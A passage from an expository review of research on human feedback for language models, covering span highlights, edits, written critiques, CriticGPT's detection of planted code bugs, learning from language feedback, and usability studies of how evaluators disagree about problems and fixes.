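A more recent method leaves the corrections to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". They disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average and liked 0.5. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version of the answer formed a preference pair with the next, and the later version was labeled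 as preferred.

The table gives the quality of the trained models as Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of comparisons between them.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Preferences between two original answers | 1465 |
| Preferring the version with one passage rewritten | 1525 |
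| Preferring the final rewrite to the original | 1612 |
| Preferring each version to the one before | 1634 |

Annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two answers and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, to compare them and highlight passages. The extra time made possible the rise in rating from 1465, for the model trained on ordinary preferences, to 1634. A lead of 169 points predicts winning about 73% of comparisons. The estimate is rough, because it comes from 263 human comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. A footnote in the paper instead compares the 9% with the rise from 1612 to 1634, but both of those models depended on the highlights, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

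Annotators' agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible, while agreement on the better answer was moderate, at 0.47 on a similar chance-corrected scale. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that they hadn't asked annotators to mark everything, so two people could mark different passages and accept each other's marks as reasonable. They didn't test whether annotators would. Training worked despite the low agreement, perhaps because a mark can be useful even if another person wouldn't have made it.

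### Different people for critiques and edits

In the HelpSteer3 project, three to five critics wrote about each response, and different people edited it. Wang and colleagues gave the editors only the three critiques whose overall ratings agreed best, because they had noticed that a critic who disagreed with everyone else was usually mistaken. This filter would also discard a critique from the only critic to notice a real fault.

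The team trained one model to write critiques like the human ones and another to edit responses using them. To test whether the critiques helped, they trained a second editing model on the same edits without the critiques. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the original responses scored 85.0. Editing with critiques raised this to 86.4, while editing without them lowered it to 84.5. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, editing raised the score from 57.6 to 64.4 with critiques and to 67.4 without them. The differences on Arena Hard are about as large as the margin of error. The results fit the idea that an editor can improve answers to easy requests unaided but needs someone to identify the problems in answers to hard ones.

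Imitating human edits also led the editing model to return the response unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the critiques described clear faults. According to the team, this happened because human editors keep most of the original words, so a model trained to predict an edit word by word can do well by copying. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored good edits higher than unchanged responses stopped the copying.

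### Three ways to learn from one edit

People often edit the output of AI writing and coding assistants because they need the result, so developers can collect these edits without hiring annotators. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a single edit can serve as a demonstration, a preference or a cost, and work out what a developer must assume in each case. Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is the model's output and $y'$ is the edited version.

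Using the edited version $y'$ as a demonstration trains the model to imitate it, which assumes that it is close to ideal. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability, across all drafts, that the user's edit produces the ideal output. Under the team's assumptions, editing leaves at most $1 - \gamma$ of the original distance between the model's outputs and the ideal ones. At most 10% of the distance remains if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but up to 90% may remain if $\gamma$ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edits perfectly will still be that far from ideal, however many edits it learns from.

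Old edits can even be worse than what a new model writes by itself. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems but kept much of its wording. When the team trained a newer model to imitate the English-to-Hindi edits, the share of translations that passed all seven of an AI judge's quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Ordinary DPO, which treated the edits as preferred outputs, made no measurable difference. The team's own method makes both the old output and its edit less probable, the old output more so, while protecting the new model's own translations. It raised the share by 14.9 points. Professional translators who checked a sample found a rise of 13.8 points, but also a 3.5-point fall in accuracy. The edits were poor examples to copy, but they still held useful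 information about style.

A developer who treats the edit as a preference assumes only that $y'$ is better than $y$. Misra and colleagues express this as

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

where $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user changes $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the probability that an ideal model would give to each output. If an ideal model would write "The drug halved hospital admissions" nine times as often as "The drug halved deaths", users must be nine times as likely to change "deaths" to "admissions" as the reverse. Needless changes do little harm under this assumption if users make them equally often in both directions. They do more harm if editors share a habit, such as always preferring a wordier phrase, because the model will learn the habit as an improvement.

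In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue that edits give reliable preferences "by construction", because an editor sets out to make the text better. That claim is too strong. In OpenAI's summarisation project, other people chose the edited version only 84% of the time. Preferences also can't do much for a model that rarely produces a good output. Berger and colleagues' base model often translated the instructions, instead of the text, into Russian, and scored 65.1 out of 100 on an automatic measure of quality. Training it on preferences alone raised the score to 72.9, while training it to imitate the edits raised it to 93.6. The highest score, 94.8, came from imitation followed by a method that combined imitation with preferences.

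Misra and colleagues compared the first two approaches using a language model as the user. This simulated user had hidden style preferences, such as wanting bullet points. A "strong" user edited for all of these preferences at once, while a "weak" user edited for only a few at a time. The table shows how much a strong user later edited the trained model's outputs, relative to their length, so lower numbers are better.

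| Training | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation worked much better with thorough training edits, as the theory predicts, and made almost no difference with partial ones. With partial edits, preferences did better than imitation on both tasks. Combining preferences and imitation was far better for summaries but not for emails. The simulated users always knew what they wanted, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods would work with people who overlook faults or make needless changes.

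Finally, a developer can train a model to predict how much users will edit an output, then use reinforcement learning to reduce the predicted amount of editing. This assumes that the worst outputs need the most editing. But changing "deaths" to "admissions" corrects a serious error with one word, while making an accurate email friendlier may change every sentence. The predictions must also be accurate for outputs unlike those that users have edited. The team analysed this approach mathematically but did not run it, because a cautious version that allows for prediction errors is hard to compute.

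In this theory, all three approaches aim for a model whose outputs people edit as little as possible, while keeping it close to the original model. That standard counts an accurate email as a failure if the user rewrites it for tone, and it treats a false sentence as successful if nobody notices the error.

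## Written critiques and the faults people miss

Another person can check a written critique of the drug summary, such as "the source has no result for deaths", against the source in a few seconds. They would have to compare the whole summary with the source again to check a flag with no explanation.

Some critiques only identify a fault, while others, such as "the source reports hospital admissions, not deaths", also include the fix. When a single word is wrong, a critique that gives the right one provides a learner with about as much information as an edit. So if critiques improve a model only when they contain the fix, their success doesn't show that people can point out faults and leave the fixing to someone else.

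### What annotators missed in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) helped some annotators find faults, which also revealed how many faults the others had missed. Annotators at OpenAI read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could use, change or ignore.

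Annotators with this help found about 50% more faults. They found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated the summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional faults were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too.

To check whether the extra critiques were just false alarms, the team had annotators write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and people with help found it 45% of the time. The annotators also judged other people's critiques of their misleading summaries, and accepted as valid 73% of those from people working alone and 71% of those from people with help. With help, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but these figures imply that invalid ones also rose,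 from about 0.23 to 0.39.

People working alone thus missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, in a task that Saunders and colleagues describe as not very hard for people. People probably miss a smaller share of ordinary faults, since the writers had tried to hide the planted ones. The instructions also told annotators to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have led them to miss more. Judges found the model's critiques helpful less often than human ones, but the model could still point out faults that a particular person had overlooked.

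### Faults a model detects but does not explain

A model that writes summaries can also judge them and criticise them. Saunders and colleagues put these three abilities on one scale by measuring how good a summary each of them produces:

- For generation, the model writes one summary.
- For telling good from bad, it writes two and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a fault.
- For critique, it writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person rates how serious each critique is, counting invalid ones as the least serious, and the summary with the less serious critique wins.

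Suppose that 40% of a model's summaries are sound. Someone who always chose a sound summary when at least one of the two was sound would end up with one $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time. If the model's own verdicts led to a sound summary 55% of the time and its critiques did so 48% of the time, the model would be detecting some faults that its critiques didn't convey. (These numbers are invented.)

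The team found a gap of this kind for summaries, about the same size in small and large models. They also found a gap for logic puzzles, but for addition and multiple-choice reading questions the critiques did better than the verdicts. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into words.

However, a model can reach a correct verdict without knowing what the fault is. The researchers point out that it might recognise the writing style of an annotator whose summaries often contain faults, and mark a summary down for the style alone. In later work at OpenAI, researchers trained models to say whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, other models that wrote critiques still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Verdicts and critiques can therefore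 each reveal faults that the other misses.

People may also notice a problem before they can explain it. Wentworth's neck hurt hours before he worked out that the angle of his screen was the cause. A developer who accepts a flag only with a written reason will reject the correct flags that judges can't explain.

### Bugs planted in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and these descriptions served as an answer key. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

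Other contractors wrote their own reviews of the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who compared the critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the models' more than 80% of the time.

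The team also tested critiques on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a person had already noticed. This sample should have favoured people, because it left out every bug that the first person had missed. Contractors still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to their writing fewer comments than the models. The contractors also sometimes didn't know the code libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The smaller number of comments suggests that the contractors missed many bugs because they stopped looking too soon. Flower's team similarly thought that writers who find one large problem stop looking for others.

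Human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the models' critiques did, although CriticGPT made fewer of both than ChatGPT. One program, for example, was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. But it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, although no one had asked for any other kind of access.

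Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique, and they more often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them than added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than it did, but more than people working alone. The people therefore contributed mainly by deciding whether each complaint was justified, which fits the earlier argument that confirming a fault somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it.

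### Catching more and complaining falsely

A critique with more comments is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to describe one that doesn't exist. Suppose each comment independently has a 25% chance of identifying the real bug and a 15% chance of describing an invented one. A critique with two comments then has a 44% chance of identifying the real bug and a 28% chance of including an invented one. With five comments, the chances rise to 76% and 56%.

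McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques of each program, and the search chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + c \cdot n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $c$ is a constant. Raising $c$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more false complaints. It has much the same effect as lowering a judge's threshold for reporting a fault. Teams of people and CriticGPT did better than any setting of $c$ achieved for the model alone, because they made fewer false complaints for the same thoroughness.

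The researchers don't know which setting would train the best model, because it was too expensive to collect separate human judgements and train a separate model for each one. They assume that judges who catch more bugs produce better training data, but acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent biases.

Two further tests measured how much critics helped when nobody had planted a bug. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because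 the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Even so, the test found serious faults in hundreds of answers that an annotator had rated "flawless".

In the second test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem worked, without running any code. The critiques did not help significantly. The team suspects this is because it drew many samples from ChatGPT to get a working solution to each problem, but generated only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early one, and current models are much better at code, so the result is weak evidence of what critics can do now.

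### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that people still miss many faults when they work alone. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual errors.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts detect planted errors. The researchers deliberately made some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos wrong, then asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three, and 55% of those wrong by four. They agreed less with a wrong rating than with a correct one 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

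The experts also rarely revised their ratings after seeing the AI system's ratings, and made a helpful change in only 16% of the cases where the system was correct. Assistance can't reduce misses if judges ignore it, but judges who follow it too readily will accept its false alarms.

People who look for faults in the same text often find different ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in AI summaries. Their agreement was 0.34 on one set of summaries and 0.28 on another, on a scale from 0 (their marks never overlapped) to 1 (they always did). Gemma 3, a small model from Google, reached only 0.16 with one of the two people. Telling the AI annotators to be more lenient made them mark more errors, so developers can't assume that an instruction will change a model's strictness in the intended direction.

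Low overlap can be useful if the different complaints are valid, because two critics together will then find more than either would alone. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) has a small example from research papers on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but missed two faulty Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table. It also found three errors that the human had missed. Together they found seven errors, though the numbers are tiny and GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

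Human critics are still needed, even with AI critics available. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted contradictions into research papers and tested whether AI reviewing systems could find them. The systems did relatively poorly, although the contradictions should have been easier to find than natural errors, since people who checked 50 of them rated 34% as not fitting the neighbouring sentences.

### People criticise and a model writes the fix

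If people are better at finding faults than at fixing them, a developer could ask them only for critiques and have a model write the fixes. Two 2023 papers by overlapping teams tested this with a method called imitation learning from language feedback. A person writes feedback on a model's output, a model uses the feedback to write new versions, and a filter selects a good one. The original model then trains to imitate the selected version.

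In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a small code model and a benchmark of easy Python problems. They collected feedback on problems the model had failed to solve in 30 attempts, then trained a second copy of the model to write fixes from that feedback. Automatic tests rejected the fixes that didn't work, and the team trained the original model on the 78 programs that remained. The table compares the results with those from training on other programs for the same problems.

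| Training programs | Solved in one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Solutions supplied with the benchmark | 22% | 63% |
| Fixes written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Fixes written by the model from people's feedback | 36% | 68% |
| Feedback and fixes both written by InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

The model's fixes were at least as good for training as people's fixes, though with only 100 test problems the difference between 33% and 36% could easily be due to chance. The supplied solutions were also correct but helped less, perhaps because they looked less like what the model would write. InstructGPT gave poor feedback, sometimes praising a program that had failed the tests ("Great job!"), while the human feedback was always relevant and addressed more bugs per program. Models have improved greatly since then, and the researchers expected this gap to shrink.

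*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used the method on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, one annotator compared two AI summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A model then used the feedback to write five revisions of the third summary and chose the one it rated as following the feedback best.

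Judges preferred the summaries of a model trained on these revisions to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on the annotators' ideal summaries. This difference is within the margin of error, and in a second round of judging the rates were 36.0% and 35.4%. Critiques therefore worked about as well as demonstrations, but neither produced summaries as good as the human-written ones.

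Only a combined system matched human quality, winning 50.8% of comparisons. It generated 64 summaries with the model trained on revisions and picked one using a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences. The same selection method won 45.1% when applied to a model that hadn't learned from the feedback. Preferences therefore improved the summaries more than critiques did in this study, but the method required generating 64 summaries for every one used.

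Critiques didn't save the annotators much time either. A critique took 182.5 seconds on average, compared with 195.5 for an ideal summary and 61.5 for a preference. But the annotators wrote the ideal summary last, when they already knew the post and had thought about what a summary needed, so writing one without that preparation would probably have taken longer.

### Did the model need the critique?

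A model may improve an output without any feedback. When Scheurer and colleagues asked the model for a better summary, judges preferred the new version to the original 59.4% of the time. Human feedback raised this to 63.9%, a smaller gain than the request alone produced. Choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%.

Saunders and colleagues had found something similar when a model revised its summaries using its own critiques. The critiques helped only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Revising a summary several times without a critique and keeping the best version may have worked even better.

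Feedback made more difference to whether a revision fixed the specific fault the annotator had named. Judges found that revisions fixed it 30.8% of the time without feedback, 49.6% with feedback, and 57.4% with feedback when the best of five revisions was selected. So even the selected revisions often failed to fix a fault that a person had described in plain words.

Even the annotators who had named a shortcoming fixed it in their own ideal summaries only 74% of the time. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can describe a fault and still fail to fix it. The 48-token limit on the ideal summaries and possible mistakes by the judges may explain part of the shortfall.

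### How much of the feedback was already a fix?

In the code experiment, automatic tests had already detected that every program was faulty. Annotators were instructed to write both what was wrong and how to fix it, in words instead of code. In one example, the annotator explained that the program adds up the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive numbers, then said to disregard negatives and zero. To fix the program, a competent programmer would only need to translate that instruction into Python.

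The annotators also wrote a working fix for each program, and Chen and colleagues discarded the feedback of anyone whose fix failed the tests. They used 44 of the human fixes to train the model that wrote the others. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a fix described by someone who could have made it themselves, but not how well the method works with people who can see that a program is wrong but can't repair it.

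*Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (Ling and Fidler, 2017) also mixes diagnosis with fixes. Crowd workers looked at photographs with AI captions. They described one mistake at a time in a sentence, marked the wrong words, and corrected them. When a picture of a dog was captioned "a cat sitting on a sidewalk next to a street," one worker wrote, "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat."

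Of 2,999 comments on something that needed replacing, 2,674 (89%) named the correct word, slightly more than the 2,664 that named the wrong one. When something was missing from a caption, 246 of 334 comments (74%) named it. The instructions had asked for both the mistake and the correction, so people might offer fewer corrections if they weren't asked for them. But in a task this simple, the easiest way to explain a mistake, such as calling a dog a cat, is to give the correct word.

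Ling and Fidler trained a second network to read these comments and reward or penalise each phrase of a new caption. From the worker's sentence about the dog, it could reward "a dog" as well as penalise "a cat". A comment that only pointed out the mistake would have supported the penalty but not the reward. On a combined measure of similarity to human captions, a model trained on corrected captions scored 105.5, and adding the comments raised this only slightly, to 106.0. Ling and Fidler didn't test comments that left out the correction.

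Scheurer and colleagues let annotators write any kind of feedback, but 77% of it concerned coverage, meaning important information missing from the summary, and only 16% concerned accuracy. Many coverage comments must have been partly prescriptions, since an annotator who names an omission also says what to add.

An earlier study by the same team, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), allows a rough comparison between feedback that had to prescribe a fix and feedback that didn't. The researchers wrote 100 pieces of feedback themselves, under instructions to say how to improve each summary. Judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on the unrevised summaries 57% of the time. When the team repeated the training in 2023 with 100 pieces of unrestricted feedback from hired annotators, the model did no better than one trained on unrevised summaries. The researchers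 suspect that the difference in feedback was a major cause, since their own comments had often stated what the new summary should include. But they had also changed how they selected revisions and who judged the results, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prescribing a fix.

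## What design research found about problem reports and proposed fixes

In a list of rules for writers that *The Guardian* published in 2010, the novelist Neil Gaiman wrote that when people say something is wrong or doesn't work for them, they are "almost always right", but when they say exactly what is wrong and how to fix it, they are "almost always wrong" (quoted in WIST, a collection of quotations, 2014).

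The second half of the rule covers explanations as well as fixes, so Gaiman would trust a reader's report that something is wrong but not the reader's account of what is wrong. He also had particular judges in mind, since the rule just before this one tells writers to show their work to friends whose opinion they respect and who like that kind of writing. The Marginalian (2012), a literary website, reprints the whole list.

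Gaiman's list includes no evidence, but research on usability (how easily people can use a website or program) bears on both claims, because usability evaluators report problems and propose changes for a living. Some run usability tests, in which they watch people attempt realistic tasks. Others do expert reviews, in which they inspect the screens themselves and predict where users will have trouble.

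### Seventeen teams and one hotel website

In March 2003, 17 professional teams with an average of 15 years' experience independently evaluated the online booking system of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Nine ran usability tests and eight did expert reviews. *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable* (Molich, Jeffries and Dumas, 2007) rated the recommendations in all 84 comments about the six problems that at least ten teams had reported.

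Each recommendation received two scores out of five. One, for usefulness, measured whether the idea would solve the problem without causing new ones. The other measured how precisely the comment described what the hotel's developers should do. Only 14 of the 84 comments (17%) scored at least 4 on both, and eight of the 17 teams wrote none of these.

In one of the six problems, users clicked the credit card logos to choose a card, and nothing happened. One team suggested making the logos react like buttons, even if clicking them had no effect on the booking. This scored 5.0 for usefulness and 4.3 for precision. Another team thought the logos served no purpose and suggested removing them. This was perfectly precise but scored only 1.3 for usefulness, because the logos tell customers which cards the hotel accepts. A third team suggested changing the logos' appearance to discourage people from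 clicking. This scored 5.0 for usefulness but 1.0 for precision, because it left every decision to the developers.

All three teams had detected the same real problem. The team that wanted to remove the logos went wrong because it didn't know why they were there. Users were also puzzled by a room type called "Run_Of_House". In the hotel trade this means the hotel chooses the room at check-in, but only one team showed any sign of knowing that. One recommendation was to delete the room type, which Molich and colleagues considered bad advice because the hotel might need it. A customer's confusion is enough to show that the label doesn't work, but choosing whether to rename, explain or delete it requires some knowledge of the hotel business.

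These results support a weaker claim than Gaiman's. Only 14 recommendations scored below 2 for usefulness. The average scores, calculated from the figures for each team, were about 3.4 for usefulness and 3.1 for precision, so a typical recommendation would have solved a significant part of the problem but left some important decisions open. Vagueness was at least as common a failing as a bad idea. But a judge who edits an AI system's output has to choose particular words, so a judge with a sound but incomplete idea has to make up the rest.

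The teams also recommended a change in 79 of the 84 comments, although they had been asked to propose a solution only if they were reasonably sure it would help. No team later expressed doubts about how useful its recommendations were. Similarly, translators who were asked to correct sentences changed some that were already accurate. Developers therefore can't count on judges to propose a fix only when they have a good one.

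The 17% figure depends heavily on the opinions of Molich and his two co-authors, who did the rating themselves. At first their scores fell within one point of each other only 52% of the time, which rose to 79% after three rounds of discussion. They didn't test any of the fixes on users, and the website's developers weren't available to comment. The raters were therefore predicting how users would respond to a change, as an expert reviewer does.

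The study also doesn't show that the teams were better at detecting problems than at fixing them, because the researchers chose six problems that had each already been detected by at least ten teams. Those six accounted for only 84 of the 747 problem reports the teams submitted.

Watching users may help people write better fixes. Of the 45 recommendations from teams that ran usability tests, 11 were good, compared with three of the 36 from expert reviewers. Molich and colleagues warn that this difference may not hold for the other problem reports, since they didn't choose the six problems at random.

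Proposed fixes can also work well once developers have chosen among them. *On the understanding of industrial usability work in IT-systems development* (Uldall-Espersen, 2008) describes a project that produced 40 redesign proposals for an existing system. The developers implemented 30 of them, and records of six months of real use showed that usability had improved.

### Four evaluators with four different lists

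Experts who watch the same users mostly don't report the same problems, although Gaiman's claim about problems might suggest they would. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped usability tests. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one.

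The evaluators then each chose the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, and no problem appeared in all four selections. Eleven problems were considered severe by more than one evaluator, but four of those had originally been detected by only one or two evaluators. Agreement was better for severe problems than for minor ones. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a companion paper, reports that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

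Researchers call this variation the evaluator effect. They often measure it with "any-two agreement", which is the number of problems that two evaluators both reported, divided by the number that at least one of them reported:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, in *Is What You See What You Get?*, report a study in which four evaluators watched 16 recordings of people booking a flight. One evaluator reported 14 problems and another reported 17, with 10 in common, so their agreement was $10/(14 + 17 - 10)$, or 48%. The average over all pairs of evaluators was 41%.

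*The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, reports average agreement between evaluators ranging from 5% to 65%. The disagreement appeared among both novices and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. The review attributes the disagreement partly to vague instructions, including criteria so loose that evaluators could call anything a usability problem.

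Experience and better methods have not removed the effect. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recorded tests. In a group of nine who watched the same recordings, each person reported on average a third of the problems the group found, and half of those that at least one member considered critical or serious. Of the problems that several people in this group reported, 24% were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

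### When are two reports about the same problem?

To calculate agreement, someone has to decide which reports describe the same problem. Sauro and colleagues easily matched a report that seat prices were unclear with one saying users couldn't tell that some seats cost extra. They also merged a complaint that the travel insurance page was cluttered with a suggestion to move the flight details to where the insurance message was. Other researchers might have counted these as two problems.

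These decisions about which reports match can greatly change the measured agreement. Suppose two evaluators each write ten reports. Agreement is 11% (2/18) if a strict reader matches two pairs, and 43% (6/14) if a more generous reader matches six.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær tested this in a 2008 study. Fifty novice evaluators matched problem reports individually and then in teams, and ten experts independently matched the same reports. The evaluator effect was about the same size in all three cases, with agreement of around 40%. But individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers shouldn't assume there is a correct way to match reports, and that the matching largely determines how big the evaluator effect appears to be.

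Measured agreement between problem reports therefore depends on the rule for comparing them, as alpha did for rewritten sentences. The 41% agreement between lists of usability problems is weak evidence of how often two judges would agree on a yes-or-no flag for a single AI output.

### Missed problems and false ones

Evaluators' agreement can be low even when all their reports are correct. Suppose a website has 100 real problems, and two evaluators each notice a random half of them and report nothing else. On average, 25 problems will appear in both reports and 75 in at least one, so their agreement will be 33%. On the same assumptions, the review's range of 5% to 65% corresponds to evaluators who each notice between about 10% and 79% of the problems.

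Gaiman claims that complaints are usually right, which can be true even if people overlook most of what they could complain about. The evaluator effect is stronger evidence against treating one judge's silence as proof that an output is sound. Molich's experience also suggests that many differences between evaluators arise because some of them overlook problems. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports his finding that evaluators who missed a problem mostly agree that it is one when somebody points it out.

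But some reports are wrong, and how many depends on what the person is reporting. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, count a problem from a usability test as true if at least one user ran into it. A problem from an expert review is only a suspicion that users will have trouble. Their rule of thumb is that experts reviewing an interface early in a project find about half of the true problems, and that about half of the problems they report are false.

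This rule applies to reviewers who look at a mock-up one screen at a time after a developer has explained it. Lauesen and Musgrove think reviewers who work through realistic tasks on a finished system can find nearly as many true problems as a usability test. They also say good code reviewers can find around 90% of the bugs with few false reports. The 90% figure looks optimistic beside the CriticGPT study, in which experienced contractors caught fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT.

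Evaluators can report false problems even when they are watching real users. After merging duplicates, Sauro and colleagues had 61 distinct issues, and they removed 23 (38%) that were suggestions or observations of things that weren't problems. One of the removed issues was that a participant had selected a single traveller, then added a second later and completed the booking without difficulty. Some evaluators also reported points that confused them but that no participant had mentioned.

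Gaiman's readers are like the users in a usability test, since they report whether a story worked for them. Chatbot users do the same when they press thumbs-down because an answer didn't help. Paid judges of AI outputs are often more like expert reviewers. A developer may ask them whether a summary is accurate or whether an answer would help someone else, and they can be wrong about both. Gaiman's rule therefore gives less reason to trust their flags than to trust those of ordinary users, even though paid judges are usually more careful.

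### Developers who preferred the redesigns

In *Comparing usability problems and redesign proposals as input to practical systems development* (Frøkjær and Hornbæk, 2005), 43 evaluators produced problem reports and redesign proposals for Jobindex, one of Denmark's largest job portals. The site's developers rated the redesign proposals as more useful in their work than the problem reports, which is the opposite of what we would expect if problem reports are mostly right and proposed fixes mostly wrong.

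The student evaluators spent about eight to ten hours looking for problems. Most then spent about ten more hours on three redesigns, each with up to a page of explanation and two pages of illustrations. Four members of the Jobindex team, including its founding director, rated the results. Frøkjær and Hornbæk's *Input from usability evaluation in the form of problems and redesigns* describes the interviews that followed.

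The developers already knew about most of the problems. Some didn't matter much to them, and they hadn't had time to deal with others. The overlap made the reports less useful, but it is also evidence that the students were usually right, because the developers knew the site best. The developers still used the reports to decide what to work on first, partly by counting how many people had complained about the same problem.

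The redesigns gave the developers new ideas. They had long known that the site's single menu, which mixed counties and cities, was a problem, but they hadn't considered one student's suggestion to split it into three lists, for counties, cities and countries.

Even redesigns that the developers rejected could be useful, because a drawing of a different screen often showed them what the evaluator had found wrong with the existing one. They rejected some redesigns because the programming would have been too complicated, and others because the new design wouldn't work for printed CVs. One developer liked a proposed solution but considered the problem irrelevant, and called it the right solution with "the wrong rationale". This reverses Gaiman's rule, since the developer thought the complaint was mistaken and the fix was good.

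Attempting a fix can help the evaluator too. *Studying usability evaluation to improve its practical utility* (Frøkjær and Hornbæk, 2004) describes a study in which 20 people kept diaries while they evaluated shopping websites. At least five noticed new problems only when they began to redesign the site. Another had listed the buying procedure as a serious problem, but later decided that it wasn't complicated enough to cause errors. Asking the evaluators only to flag problems would have missed both the new problems and the correction.

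The Jobindex comparison was uneven. Each redesign took about three hours and addressed the problems the students considered most critical, whereas problem reports are usually brief. The ratings also measured how useful the proposals were to developers, who have their own reasons to prefer some fixes. One said a suggestion requiring four months of development was less useful than one that corrected a small problem in ten minutes. Nobody tested whether the redesigns made the site easier to use. None of the developers wanted to receive only problems or only redesigns.

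### Fixes as evidence about the fault

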